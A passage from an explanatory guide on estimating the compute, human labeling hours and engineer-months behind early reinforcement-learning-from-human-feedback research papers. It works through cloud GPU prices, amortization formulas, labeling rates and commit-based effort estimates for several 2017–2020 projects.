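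Small reinforcement learning projects also have fewer ways to reduce the compute a test needs. Rahtz did use toy tasks, but a method that works on a toy task may still fail on Atari, and finding out requires training an Atari agent for most of a day. Because of the instability he ran into, each test also has to be repeated for every seed.

A third difference is that the running example's published total already includes some of what a multiplier is supposed to add. A language model paper of the kind Cottier and colleagues studied is mostly about one big run, whereas 104 of the running example's 196 published Atari runs are ablations, which many projects would count as development work.

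Mixing up the denominators can therefore ruin an estimate, even when each ratio comes from a reputable source and the arithmetic is right. Multiplying one 24-hour Atari run by 2.2 gives 53 K80-hours for the whole project, about 1% of what the published runs took. Multiplying the published total by 2,000 gives more than 9 million K80-hours.

### A multiplier for the running example

It is safer to treat the unpublished work as a number of extra runs and add it to the published total. If Christiano and colleagues needed as much exploratory work as Rahtz, the equivalent of 90 to 200 runs, their project would have used 6,800 to 9,500 K80-hours, or 1.5 to 2 times the published total. If the whole project took the equivalent of 2,000 runs, like the one Strubell and colleagues logged, it would have used 48,000 K80-hours, about 10 times the published total.

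Some evidence suggests a figure in the lower part of this range. Christiano and colleagues used standard settings for their reinforcement learning algorithms and report adjusting only one, for robotics. They could test many ideas on the robotics tasks, where two of the new behaviors took less than an hour to train, and they used a synthetic judge so they didn't have to wait for contractors. Rahtz, in contrast, wrote his own reinforcement learning algorithm, which he later advised others not to do. But Christiano and colleagues had to find a method that worked, while Rahtz was following a published one.

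Multiplying the published-run total by 3, with a range of 1.5 to 10, seems reasonable. The 3 is a judgment, and the ends of the range come from the two measured projects. This gives a project total of about 14,000 K80-hours, with a range of 7,000 to 47,000.

The upper end could fit within the time available. Google began renting out K80s on February 21, 2017, according to Barrus, and the preprint appeared in June, about 16 weeks later. Using 47,000 K80-hours in that time would have taken 17 or 18 machines running constantly, which a well-funded laboratory could easily have rented. A project 80 times the size of the published total would have needed about 140 machines, which is much harder to believe for a paper with six authors.

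### Checking a bill against its prices

Rahtz's project is also a rare case where a list of hours can be compared with an actual bill. He paid about $850, including $650 for Compute Engine and $200 for FloydHub, a service that ran machine learning jobs on rented hardware. The hourly prices he quotes, as of writing, are $1.20 for a machine with a K80 on FloydHub, about $0.85 for a similar one on Compute Engine, and about $0.50 for an 8-core machine without a GPU on FloydHub.

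The Compute Engine part roughly adds up. The 150 GPU-hours would have cost $128 at $0.85 an hour. Rahtz doesn't quote a CPU price for Compute Engine, but at FloydHub's rate of about 6 cents per core-hour, the 7,700 core-hours would have cost another $481. The total is $609, about 6% below the bill. Google probably charged somewhat less than FloydHub for CPUs, as it did for K80 machines, so the real gap may be larger.

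Storage and idle time could explain the difference. In *How does amazon price storage?*, a forum thread about Amazon's K80 machines, a user explains that storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month whether or not the machine is running. At that rate, a 120-gigabyte disk would cost $96 over the eight months of Rahtz's project. According to another post, Amazon bills at least a full hour each time a machine starts. If Google's charges were at all similar, a bill well above hours times price would be normal.

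Rahtz used 292 GPU-hours on FloydHub, which would have cost $350 at the list price of $1.20 per hour, but he paid about $200, or $0.68 per hour. Storage and idle time can't explain the difference because they would have raised the bill. If he also ran CPU jobs on FloydHub, the gap is even wider. The price might have been lower earlier in the project, or he might have bought hours at a discount or had free credit, but it isn't clear from his account which explanation is right. The difference has little effect on the total, which would have been about $1,000 at full list prices.

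The university cluster makes a bigger difference. Its 6,000 to 24,000 core-hours were free to Rahtz, but at FloydHub's CPU rate they would have cost $375 to $1,500. Someone without a university account would have paid about $1,400 to $2,500 for the same project.

### Rental prices from 2014 to 2019

The rental price should date from when the experiments ran, a little before publication. Cottier and colleagues subtract the training time and another two months for preparation from the publication date, then take the nearest price in their database.

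Amazon announced its K80 machines on September 29, 2016 (AWS, 2016). Microsoft followed in December and Google in February 2017. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Launches Bare-Metal Cloud GPUs for Machine Learning* lists prices of $0.90 an hour at Amazon, $700 a month at Microsoft, and $0.70 an hour at Google in the United States, or $0.77 in Europe and Asia. Google added the newer P100 in beta that September, according to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017). Two months later, Google cut its prices by up to 36%, to $0.45 an hour for a K80 and $1.46 for a P100, as NVIDIA reported on its developer site.

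The V100 price comes from cost estimates by Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training the language model BERT on 64 V100s for 79 hours cost $3,751 to $12,571, or $0.74 to $2.49 per GPU-hour. The same calculation for their P100 models gives $0.43 to $1.46. The upper figure matches Google's list price, so the lower one is probably the rate for machines that Google could take back at any time.

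The price evidence is weakest for the earliest years. Amazon's main GPU offering before the K80 used Nvidia's K520. An anonymous user comment from September 2016, on a page from the cloud software company Sedai, gives the list price of Amazon's "previous GPU instances" as $0.65 an hour. The comment doesn't mention the K520, and an estimator should look for a better source before relying on this price.

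| Processor | Date | Provider | List price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| K520 (probably) | Before September 2016 | Amazon | $0.65 |
| K80 | From September 2016 | Amazon | $0.90 |
| K80 | From December 2016 | Microsoft | About $0.96 |
| K80 | From February 2017 | Google | $0.70, GPU only |
| K80 | From November 2017 | Google | $0.45, GPU only |
| P100 | From November 2017 | Google | $1.46, GPU only |
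| V100 | About 2019 | Probably Google | $2.49, GPU only |

Amazon and Microsoft charged for a whole machine, but Google charged separately for the GPU, CPUs and memory. After the price cut, Rahtz still paid about $0.85 for a Google machine whose K80 accounted for only $0.45. Google's GPU price alone would greatly understate the cost of experiments that depend heavily on CPUs, such as the Atari runs.

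Dates also affect which GPUs were available. Nvidia released the K80 in November 2014, but nobody could rent one from Amazon, Microsoft or Google until almost two years later. A group that wanted one in 2015 had to buy one or find someone who owned one.

### Discounts, credits and inflation

Few users with large workloads paid the full list price. AIwire reported that in September 2017 Google introduced discounts for GPU machines that ran for more than a week in a month. Interruptible machines were even cheaper. The user quoted on Sedai's page paid about $0.20 an hour instead of $0.65 by bidding for Amazon's spare capacity. They set their maximum bid to about $50 to avoid a shutdown during training, which risked a very large bill if the price jumped. An estimate can use the interruptible price as a lower bound, but a group paying that price would have needed code that could resume after an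 interruption.

Credits and free hardware reduce what researchers pay without changing how much computing they use. It is best to price the work at list prices first and then note what was available for free:

- New Google Cloud users received $300 in credit, according to NVIDIA. That would have paid for 12 Atari runs at $25 each.
- Google's Colaboratory service offered a K80 for nothing. Rahtz found it useful for quick tests but unsuitable for long runs because of its time limits.
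- The OpenAI Scholars program gave participants $25,000 in Amazon credits. Rahtz thought that was probably about the amount at which compute stops being a worry.
- In May 2017 Google said it would give machine learning researchers free use of 1,000 boards of its own TPU processors. It later rented them out for $6.50 an hour, according to TOP500's *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, so a board used for a full month was worth about $4,700.

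The estimator has to consider who had access to each of these, because anyone could open a Google account, but only some people had a university cluster or a place in a selective program.

Inflation matters much less. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between 2017 and 2025, and Google cut the price of a K80 by more than that in a single price cut. Adjusting for inflation is only necessary for comparisons across years, so an experiment and a grant from the same year can both be left in that year's dollars.

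### Amortized cost

For a laboratory with its own hardware, the cost is the value that the hardware loses during the experiment, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer GPUs improve on it, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. After one year, a GPU is worth about 72% of its purchase price. If $P$ is the price and $t$ the age in years at the start of the work, then

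$$\text{value at start} = \frac{P}{10^{0.14\,t}}$$

$$\text{amortized cost} \approx \text{value at start} \times \frac{\text{GPU-hours}}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

The last factor, about 0.32, is the share of its value that the hardware loses in a year at the initial rate, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

For the K80, Cottier and colleagues list a price of $5,000 at release. That is for a whole card, and a rented K80 is only half of one, so the right price is $2,500. Cottier and colleagues multiply by 1.64 for the rest of the server, which brings it to $4,100. By spring 2017 the hardware had been on the market for about 2.2 years (they allow 90 days for delivery), so it was worth about $2,000. The loss of value is then

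$$2{,}000 \times \frac{0.32}{8760} \approx \$0.07 \text{ per GPU-hour}$$

Electricity adds roughly 4 cents per GPU-hour, judging by the $9,870 that Strubell and colleagues calculate for their 239,942 GPU-hours, and brings the amortized cost to about 12 cents per hour. Renting a machine of the kind Christiano and colleagues used cost about 96 cents per hour, eight times as much.

For large language models, the difference is smaller. Cottier and colleagues find that costs based on cloud prices are about twice the amortized figure on average. Their cloud estimates already use the discounted price for a three-year commitment, because large developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals, and because some quotes the researchers requested from cloud providers were well below the public price. A small group in 2017 would have paid the hourly list price, so its gap was wider. Cloud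 prices also cover buildings, staff and idle machines, which the amortized figure leaves out.

The formula probably underestimates the cost of ownership for a small laboratory because it counts only the hours when the hardware is in use. If the machines sit idle half the time, depreciation per useful hour doubles, and the total rises from 12 cents to about 19. The factor of 1.64 comes from servers with eight powerful GPUs and may be too low for a machine with 16 CPUs and a single K80.

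The few cases with known costs don't clearly favor either method. For BLOOM, Cottier and colleagues estimate $2 million from cloud prices and $0.8 million from amortization, and the amortized estimate is closer to the roughly $1.2 million implied by the project's budget. For OPT-175B, the estimates are $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from amortization, and the cloud estimate is closer to the $1.98 million implied by the training log.

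Amortized cost also leaves out the upfront price of the hardware. To finish the published Atari runs in about ten days, a group needed twenty K80 GPUs, which come two to a card. At the 2016 price of $3,700 per card, the ten cards alone would have cost $37,000, even though the experiments would have used up only a few hundred dollars of their value. A group that could wait longer could have bought a gaming GPU instead. The user on Sedai's page pointed out in 2016 that a GTX 1080 cost $700, about a month's rent for one of Amazon's K80 machines.

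### The compute cost of the running example

Christiano and colleagues put the compute cost of one Atari run at about $25, based on their machine's rate of about $700 a month. In the preprint, this price is in a footnote supporting their claim that compute already costs about as much as non-expert feedback. The conference proceedings omit both the footnote and the claim, so an estimator who read only that version would have had to work out the price from scratch. The current preprint is also dated 2023, so a careless reader could mistake the $700 for a 2023 price.

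The $700 seems a little low for an ordinary customer. At Google's early 2017 price, the K80 alone cost about $511 for a full month. That leaves $189 for 16 CPUs and their memory, or 1.6 cents per CPU-hour, while FloydHub charged 6 cents in 2018. At FloydHub's CPU price, the machine would have cost $1.70 an hour and an Atari run about $41. That estimate is probably too high, since FloydHub was more expensive than Google. Perhaps Christiano and colleagues had a discount or rounded down. An outsider would likely have paid between $25 and $41 per run.

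At $25 per full-length run, the 195 full-length Atari runs and the short Enduro run cost about $4,900. The table uses the same rate to price the range for the whole project. It also shows what that range would have cost if the authors had owned the machines, at an amortized 12 cents per hour.

| Atari experiments | K80-hours | At the authors' rental price | Amortized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 24 | $25 | $3 |
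| All published runs | 4,700 | $4,900 | $540 |
| Project, low (1.5 times) | 7,000 | $7,300 | $810 |
| Project, central (3 times) | 14,000 | $15,000 | $1,600 |
| Project, high (10 times) | 47,000 | $49,000 | $5,400 |

At $41 per run, the published runs would have cost about $8,000, and the central estimate for the project would be about $24,000. At an hour each, the 410 published robotics runs would add only about $400 before any multiplier.

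The largest uncertainty is the amount of unpublished work, which changes the total by a factor of nearly seven between the low and high estimates. The rental price changes it by a factor of less than two. At either price, the central estimate is below the $25,000 in credits that an OpenAI Scholar received. A group with a narrower aim could have spent far less, as Rahtz did when he got a version of the method working for about $850.

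## Estimating human labeling hours

The costs so far cover only machines. Many safety papers of this period also needed people to judge what a model did, and the basic formula for their time is simple:

$$\text{labeling hours} = \frac{\text{labels} \times \text{seconds per label}}{3600}$$

This leaves out everything except the labels that end up in the training data. A fuller version is

$$\text{human hours} = \frac{(\text{labels} + \text{repeats} + \text{discards} + \text{checks}) \times \text{seconds per label}}{3600} + \text{training} + \text{waiting} + \text{supervision}$$

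Repeats are questions that several people answer so that researchers can measure agreement. Discards include answers from careless workers and clips that nobody could judge. Checks are questions with known answers, which help identify careless workers. People also need time to learn the task and may have to wait for the model to produce something to judge. Supervision is the time researchers spend writing instructions, answering questions and reviewing labels.

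Papers usually report the number of labels and sometimes the labeling speed. If the speed is missing, the estimator can borrow one from a paper with similar material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that people needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, and that for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. A speed measured on two-second clips therefore can't be used to estimate how fast people compare paragraphs.

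### Hours and wages in the running example

Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons at an average of 3 to 5 seconds each, or 4.6 to 7.6 hours of labeling. According to a footnote in the paper, 5,000 labels take about 5 hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That implies 3.6 seconds per label, so 5,500 labels would take 5.5 hours and cost $40.

Contractors did most of the labeling. An author labeled two of the eight robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short, and the authors also gave the feedback for the three new behaviors. The paper doesn't report the contractors' pay. The table compares the minimum wage with an assumed $20 an hour, which seems more realistic for a freelancer hired through a platform that charges a fee.

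| Labels | Comparisons | Hours | At $7.25 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6–7.6 | $33–55 | $92–153 |
| All seven Atari games | 38,500 | 32–53 | $233–388 | $640–1,070 |
| Six robotics tasks | 4,200 | 3.5–5.8 | $25–42 | $70–117 |
| Contractor total | 42,700 | 36–59 | $258–430 | $710–1,190 |
| Two robotics tasks, by an author | 1,400 | 1.2–1.9 | | |
| Three new behaviors, by the authors | 3,000 | 2.5–4.2 | | |
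| Total | 47,100 | 39–65 | | |

The authors' 4 to 6 hours count as human labor, but adding them to an estimate that already includes their months of research time would count them twice.

Even at $20 an hour, the contractors' labels cost at most a quarter as much as the $4,900 of computing behind the published Atari runs, because only 7 of the 196 runs used contractors. For a single run with human feedback, the labels cost more than the computing, at about $110 compared with $25.

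These hands-on hours omit some of the work. According to the paper, for example, contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. If ten people had each learned all seven games, this would have added about 6 hours.

Waiting could add much more. After 500 comparisons at the start, the labeling rate fell as training went on, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

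where $T$ is the number of frames so far. If "frames" means timesteps here, about three quarters of the remaining 5,000 labels came in the first half of a one-day run. In the last 12 hours, the agent needed only about 105 labels an hour, or 6 minutes of work. Someone paid to be available throughout would have charged for 24 hours instead of 5.5. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objects to the method partly because it needs "constant human supervision" while the agent learns.

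Christiano and colleagues avoided some of this by having contractors sign up for time slots in a spreadsheet, although the server still ran out of clips occasionally. The slots probably saved money but made the results somewhat worse. The paper lists uneven labeling as one possible reason why human feedback often did slightly worse than synthetic feedback, and attributes the irregular progress on one robotics task to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. With someone always on duty, labeling for all seven games would have taken at most 168 hours, or about $3,400 at $20 an hour.

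### Synthetic labels

Synthetic labels take no human time, so counting them as human work would greatly inflate the estimate. The 104 Atari ablation runs alone used roughly 570,000 synthetic labels, which people would have needed 480 to 790 hours to produce, about twelve times the human labeling in the whole paper.

The runs still belong in the GPU-hour estimate because the agent trains for the same 50 million timesteps no matter who provides the labels.

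A task may also need more human labels than synthetic ones. On most Atari games, human feedback did about as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and it often only matched synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Replacing 3,300 synthetic labels could therefore take up to 5,500 human ones. Synthetic labels are also only possible if a program can already compute the score, and the backflip had no such program.

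### Watching every action

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train an agent without it ever making a catastrophic mistake, even early in training. A person watched a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

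For this design, the number of labels depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues give the formula

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $C$ is the human time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. For Pong, they report 0.8 seconds, 120 catastrophes and a ratio of 166:

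$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The person had to watch about 20,000 observations to find the 120 catastrophes. Counting only the catastrophes as labels would give a minute and a half, which underestimates the labor.

Two authors did the watching, which took about 4.5 hours for each of three games, or around 13.5 hours in total. This includes waiting, because they watched continuously. They also spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels for the game Road Runner. After retraining on the corrected labels, the agent died a twentieth as often, so those 20 minutes were probably the most productive labor in the project.

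The formula also shows how quickly labeling time can grow. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, someone would have had to watch it around the clock for 110 days, or about 2,700 hours, to collect the same 120 examples. One person working 40 hours a week would need 16 months, and at $20 an hour the work would cost about $53,000.

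Saunders and colleagues estimate that someone would have to watch 100 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that an agent rarely reaches, and that this would take a year or more. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, watching that many frames would take 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. The labor required would have ruled out this experiment for almost any group, however many GPUs it had.

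### Demonstrations plus comparisons

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) took much less human time on Montezuma's Revenge, with the easier goal of getting a good score. It built on the running example's method by first training the agent to imitate recordings of an expert playing.

The paper's full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per run. At its rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, a run takes 9.1 hours of labeling. That rate is near the slow end of the 3 to 5 seconds in the running example, so the earlier estimate of 5.5 hours per game may be too low.

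The recordings add only 5.6 hours for all nine games. The paper lists their length in agent steps, and at 15 steps per second they range from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. An expert game tester had recorded them for an earlier paper, so Ibarz and colleagues did not have to make new ones, but an outsider would have had to find a skilled player. The total also excludes practice and failed attempts.

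In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, even with all 6,800 synthetic labels, but it learned when 20 minutes of recorded play were added. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Labeling hours for the same task can therefore depend heavily on the kind of feedback people give.

Most runs again used synthetic labels, which need no human hours. Contractors labeled some runs with the full schedule and some with half as many comparisons. Assuming one run of each kind for each of the nine games, they made 91,800 comparisons in about 122 hours, which would cost around $2,400 at $20 an hour. Some runs also used pairs that a program labeled by preferring the expert's clip to the agent's, and these labels need no human hours either.

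The contractors labeled clips in batches about every 6 hours, so they had little reason to wait. But each batch covered about 12 of the 500 rounds of training, so the gaps between batches made a run last more than ten days.

### Long texts

The estimate is much less certain for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied the same basic idea to a language model, GPT-2. Freelancers working through the labeling company Scale AI read a text with four possible continuations or summaries and chose the best. The paper reports 5,000 labels for a model that writes in a particular style and up to 60,000 for one that summarizes, but it doesn't report the time per label or how much the freelancers were paid.

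The amount of reading gives a rough estimate of labeling time. A summarization question could contain 500 tokens (word pieces) of source text and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each, or about 600 words. Reading it all at 250 words per minute takes 2.4 minutes. Many posts were shorter, and some labelers apparently skimmed, so half a minute per label is a plausible lower limit. For 60,000 labels, this gives 500 to 2,400 hours. At 5 seconds per label, the speed for the Atari clips, the estimate would be only 83 hours.

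The style questions had at most about 120 words, or half a minute of reading, so 5,000 labels took about 40 hours.

| Paper | Who labeled | Labels for one model | Seconds per label | Hours | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Contractors | 5,500 | 3–5 | 4.6–7.6 | $92–153 |
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | Two authors | 20,000 observations | 0.8 | 4.4 | $90 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Contractors and a game tester | 6,800, plus recordings | 4.8 | 9.3–10.5 | $185–210 |
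| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Freelancers | 5,000 | About 30 (assumed) | 40 | $800 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Freelancers | 60,000 | 30–144 (assumed) | 500–2,400 | $10,000–48,000 |

The 60,000 labels are for one of the paper's ten summarization models. Ziegler and colleagues trained five models on each of two datasets: one with 15,000 labels, one with 30,000 and three with 60,000. That makes 450,000 labels in total if no two models shared any. They also had people compare the finished models, with three judgments on each of 1,024 texts per pair of models. The paper reports 22 such comparisons for summaries, or about 68,000 further judgments, which is more than the number of labels used to train any single model.

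The reported label counts already include repeats, so the estimator should not add them again. Five different people answered each question in a 5% subset, so 60,000 labels correspond to about 50,000 distinct questions.

### Hidden hours and disagreement

Scale AI's quality control required labor that the published counts leave out. A few trusted workers first answered a large set of test questions. Scale mixed these questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues write that the number of additional labels was modest for their longer runs but could easily exceed the number of useful ones in a short run. The 40 hours for a style model could therefore be less than half of the total. Scale's customers don't see these details, so even the researchers may not have known the hours. An invoice or a quoted price per label would be a better basis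 for estimating the cost than an hourly wage.

Labeler disagreement is harder to put into a formula. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two authors agreed with each other on about 60% of questions. According to the paper's appendix, an author and a freelancer agreed on 44% for positive style and 38% for summaries of Reddit posts. (The main text gives 38% and 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between freelancers.) More labels of the same kind average out random disagreement but don't correct a habit the labelers share. The freelancers seem to have checked mainly whether a summary copied the source, which is quick to do, and the models learned to copy whole sentences.

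*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a follow-up project, used a similar number of comparisons (64,832) but put far more effort into supervision. The researchers trained every labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. (These questions had two options, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.) The label counts for the two projects therefore reflect almost none of this extra work.

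It also leaves out many of the labels. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 92,842 training comparisons and 84,625 validation comparisons in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released, even after some exclusions. The total is 2.7 times the headline figure.

A small group without a labeling company would have had to do this work itself. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes one person's attempt to use OpenAI's released code for music. The release didn't include the tools for collecting ratings. Between November 2019 and January 2020, they made about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training, but the model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The write-up suggests the most likely reason was too few ratings. At the same pace, reaching 60,000 ratings would have taken about two years.

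## Estimating engineer-months

Judging clips for the running example took Christiano, his colleagues and their contractors 39 to 65 hours. Designing the method, writing and debugging the code, running experiments and writing the paper must have taken far longer, but this labor is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. Christiano and colleagues don't report how much time anyone spent on this work, and hardly any paper does. Working time can't be inferred from the number of authors either, because a researcher may have worked on several other projects in the same months.

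A day of thinking may leave no record, unlike computing, which leaves invoices and cluster logs. While reproducing the running example, Rahtz sometimes spent several days thinking without starting any runs, so neither his cloud bill nor his code history would show that he was working on those days.

An estimator can work from the author list, the code history, a log that someone kept while reproducing the paper, or the authors' recollection. Estimates from all four have much larger errors than estimates of GPU-hours.

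### Author counts and time shares

The simplest estimate only needs the author list and a guess at how long the project lasted:

$$\text{engineer-months} = \text{authors} \times \text{average FTE share} \times \text{months}$$

The FTE share is the fraction of a full-time job that a person gave to the project. Cottier and colleagues used FTE shares to estimate staff costs for four large language models, counting from the initial experiments to publication. For three of the models, they assumed that each contributor's share had a median of 20% and a 90% probability of being between 5% and 80%. They chose these numbers by judgment, based on the type and number of contributors listed, because nobody had measured the shares.

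The running example has six authors. The project ended around June 2017, when the preprint appeared, but its start date is unknown. Google's K80 machines had been available for only 16 weeks by then, though the robotics experiments didn't need a GPU and could have started earlier. Six to twelve months is a reasonable assumption for the project's length. If each author spent 20% of their time on it, the six add up to 1.2 full-time people, which gives 7 to 14 engineer-months.

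This is probably too low, because a median is the wrong number to multiply by six. Cottier and colleagues draw the shares from a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, so its mean is well above its median. The spread $\sigma$ follows from the 90% range, and the mean follows from $\sigma$:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(0.80/0.05)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 0.84 \qquad \text{mean} = 0.20 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 0.29$$

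If each author's share is a separate draw, the six together average about 1.7 full-time people, or 10 to 21 engineer-months.

Shares chosen for large teams may also not fit a small one. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3, 284 to GPT-4 and 941 to Gemini Ultra. Many people on a list that long made only small contributions. For Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues used different shares for each role and assumed a median of about 1% for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors", and they suspect their total is still too high. In a six-author paper, by contrast, one or two people usually have to do most of the coding and experiments, which they can hardly do in one day a week. If two authors gave 80% of their time, two gave 20% and two gave 5%, they would add up to 2.1 full-time people.

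| Time given by the six authors | Full-time people | Engineer-months, 6-month project | Engineer-months, 12-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 20% each | 1.2 | 7 | 14 |
| 29% on average | 1.7 | 10 | 21 |
| Two at 80%, two at 20%, two at 5% | 2.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 80% each | 4.8 | 29 | 58 |

The top and bottom rows are both hard to believe. At 5% each, the authors would have finished the whole paper in about the time one person needed to rebuild part of it. Spending 80% each would have left the senior authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, little time for anything else. The middle rows give 7 to 25 engineer-months. A central estimate of 15 corresponds to 1.7 people for nine months.

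For a paper with a short author list, this method is accurate to within about a factor of two if the project length is roughly right. It leaves out engineers who helped without becoming authors, and it includes authors whose main contribution was a conversation. Either error could matter on a six-author paper, because leaving out one full-time engineer would lower the estimate by 6 to 12 engineer-months.

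### Commit histories

Software engineers have a similar problem with open-source projects, where volunteers and paid staff work side by side and nobody fills in timesheets. What they do have is a record of every commit, which is a saved set of changes to the code with an author and a date. Robles, González-Barahona and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Development Effort in Free/Open Source Software Projects by Mining Software Repositories*, proposed a way to convert commits into person-months, which are the same thing as engineer-months. Take a period of $n$ months. A developer with at least $\theta$ commits in that period counts as full-time, and anyone with fewer counts in proportion:

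$$\text{person-months} = n \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{commits}}{\theta}\right)$$

The slides for the paper, *Estimating Development Effort in FOSS* (2014), give an example in which a project's three developers made 100, 10 and 3 commits in three months. With a threshold of 30, the estimated effort is $3 \times (1 + 10/30 + 3/30) = 4.3$ person-months.

To set the threshold, Robles and colleagues surveyed developers of OpenStack, a cloud-computing project with 1,410 authors, and compared the answers with the commit record. *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) extended this to six large projects. The best six-month threshold was 12 commits in OpenStack, 14 in Moodle, 17 in Linux, 16 to 19 in WebKit, 24 in Ceph and 36 or 37 in MediaWiki. Twelve commits would therefore mean full-time work in OpenStack but only a third of that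 in MediaWiki. An estimator looking at a research group's code can't know which project is the closer match. Halving the thresholds for a three-month period gives roughly 6 to 18 commits, and the estimate for the three developers from the slides becomes 5 to 7.5 person-months instead of 4.3.

The thresholds also depend on errors canceling out across many people. Robles and colleagues choose the value at which the number of full-time developers mistaken for part-timers most nearly equals the number of part-timers mistaken for full-timers. In all six projects, the two numbers differed by at most one. The results are much worse for individuals. A full-time OpenStack developer with 6 commits in six months gets credit for three months instead of six, and 7 of the 37 developers who called themselves full-time had fewer than 8 commits. In the 2014 study, even the most accurate threshold put only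 78% of respondents in the right group. At that rate, a paper with six authors would have one or two in the wrong group, with few others to balance them out. Robles and colleagues say they can't ensure meaningful results for small projects.

There is also little to check the totals against. The OpenStack estimate for the second half of 2013 was 2,634 person-months, or 439 people working full-time, while the OpenStack Foundation put the number of professional developers at around 250. Part-time work may explain the gap, and project members told Robles and colleagues that the estimate sounded reasonable, but this is weak confirmation.

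Research code adds other problems. The six open-source projects review changes before accepting them and encourage developers to combine several commits into one, which a person working alone has little reason to do. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes a two-year project to train an agent for a strategy game, with "thousands of experiment runs and hundreds of commits". Even 200 commits spread evenly over two years would be 50 every six months, which is above all six thresholds. The formula, which doesn't count experiment runs, would therefore return 24 months of full-time work, although the author only claims to have spent "a good chunk" of their time on the project.

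Most papers of the period can't be estimated this way because they have no public code. According to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018), *Science* reported that only 6% of presenters shared code in a sample of 400 papers from top AI conferences. Christiano and colleagues don't mention a code release either. Some groups that release code upload the finished version in one commit, which leaves no history. Where a history exists, its dates are probably more useful than its commit counts, since the first commit shows that the project had started by then. That helps in estimating project length, the weakest input to the author-count method.

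### Reproduction logs

A third source is someone who rebuilt the paper's method and tracked the time. In the running example, that is Rahtz, who expected the side project to take about three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took around eight. Part of the overrun came from underestimating the hours for each stage, but a large part came from other things in his life, so eight months is a poor guide to how much he worked.

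The split between stages is more informative. Rahtz tracked his hours on a side project for the first time and found that debugging took far longer than writing code. Getting the method to work in one supposedly simple environment took four times as long as the initial implementation. He had a similar impression from his earlier machine learning projects. An estimate based on how long a few thousand lines of code would take to type will therefore be far too low.

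Converting Rahtz's eight months into engineer-months requires assuming how many hours he worked each week. He gives an hour a day as an example of a side project's pace, which would total about 240 hours. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, another part-time learner's account, reports about 15 hours a week, which would total about 520 hours over eight months. At 40 hours a week, an engineer-month is about 173 hours, so the reproduction probably took 1.4 to 3 engineer-months.

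The time Rahtz spent on his reproduction may be a lower bound on the labor behind the original work, because he started with a method known to work. Christiano and colleagues had to find the idea first, and Rahtz came away thinking that finding interesting, tractable and concrete ideas is much harder than implementing them. Christiano's team also ran far more experiments than he did, organized contractors and wrote a paper.

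But a reproduction also includes work that the authors may have avoided. Rahtz was learning as he went. He lost a couple of months to the normalization mistake because he prepared the observations correctly for one training loop but forgot to do so for the other. Someone more experienced might have spotted this in a week. Reproducers also have to recover details missing from the paper. The original team had to find settings that worked too, but it didn't have to guess what someone else had done. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who reproduced the Deep Q-Network, a well-known Atari agent, point out that publications can't always describe every important parameter setting and engineering solution.

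An experienced reproducer has little of this extra work to do, so the log is close to a true lower bound. A beginner's log isn't strictly a bound in either direction. Rahtz's log makes a total of one or two engineer-months for the running example look implausible, but it doesn't rule out 30.

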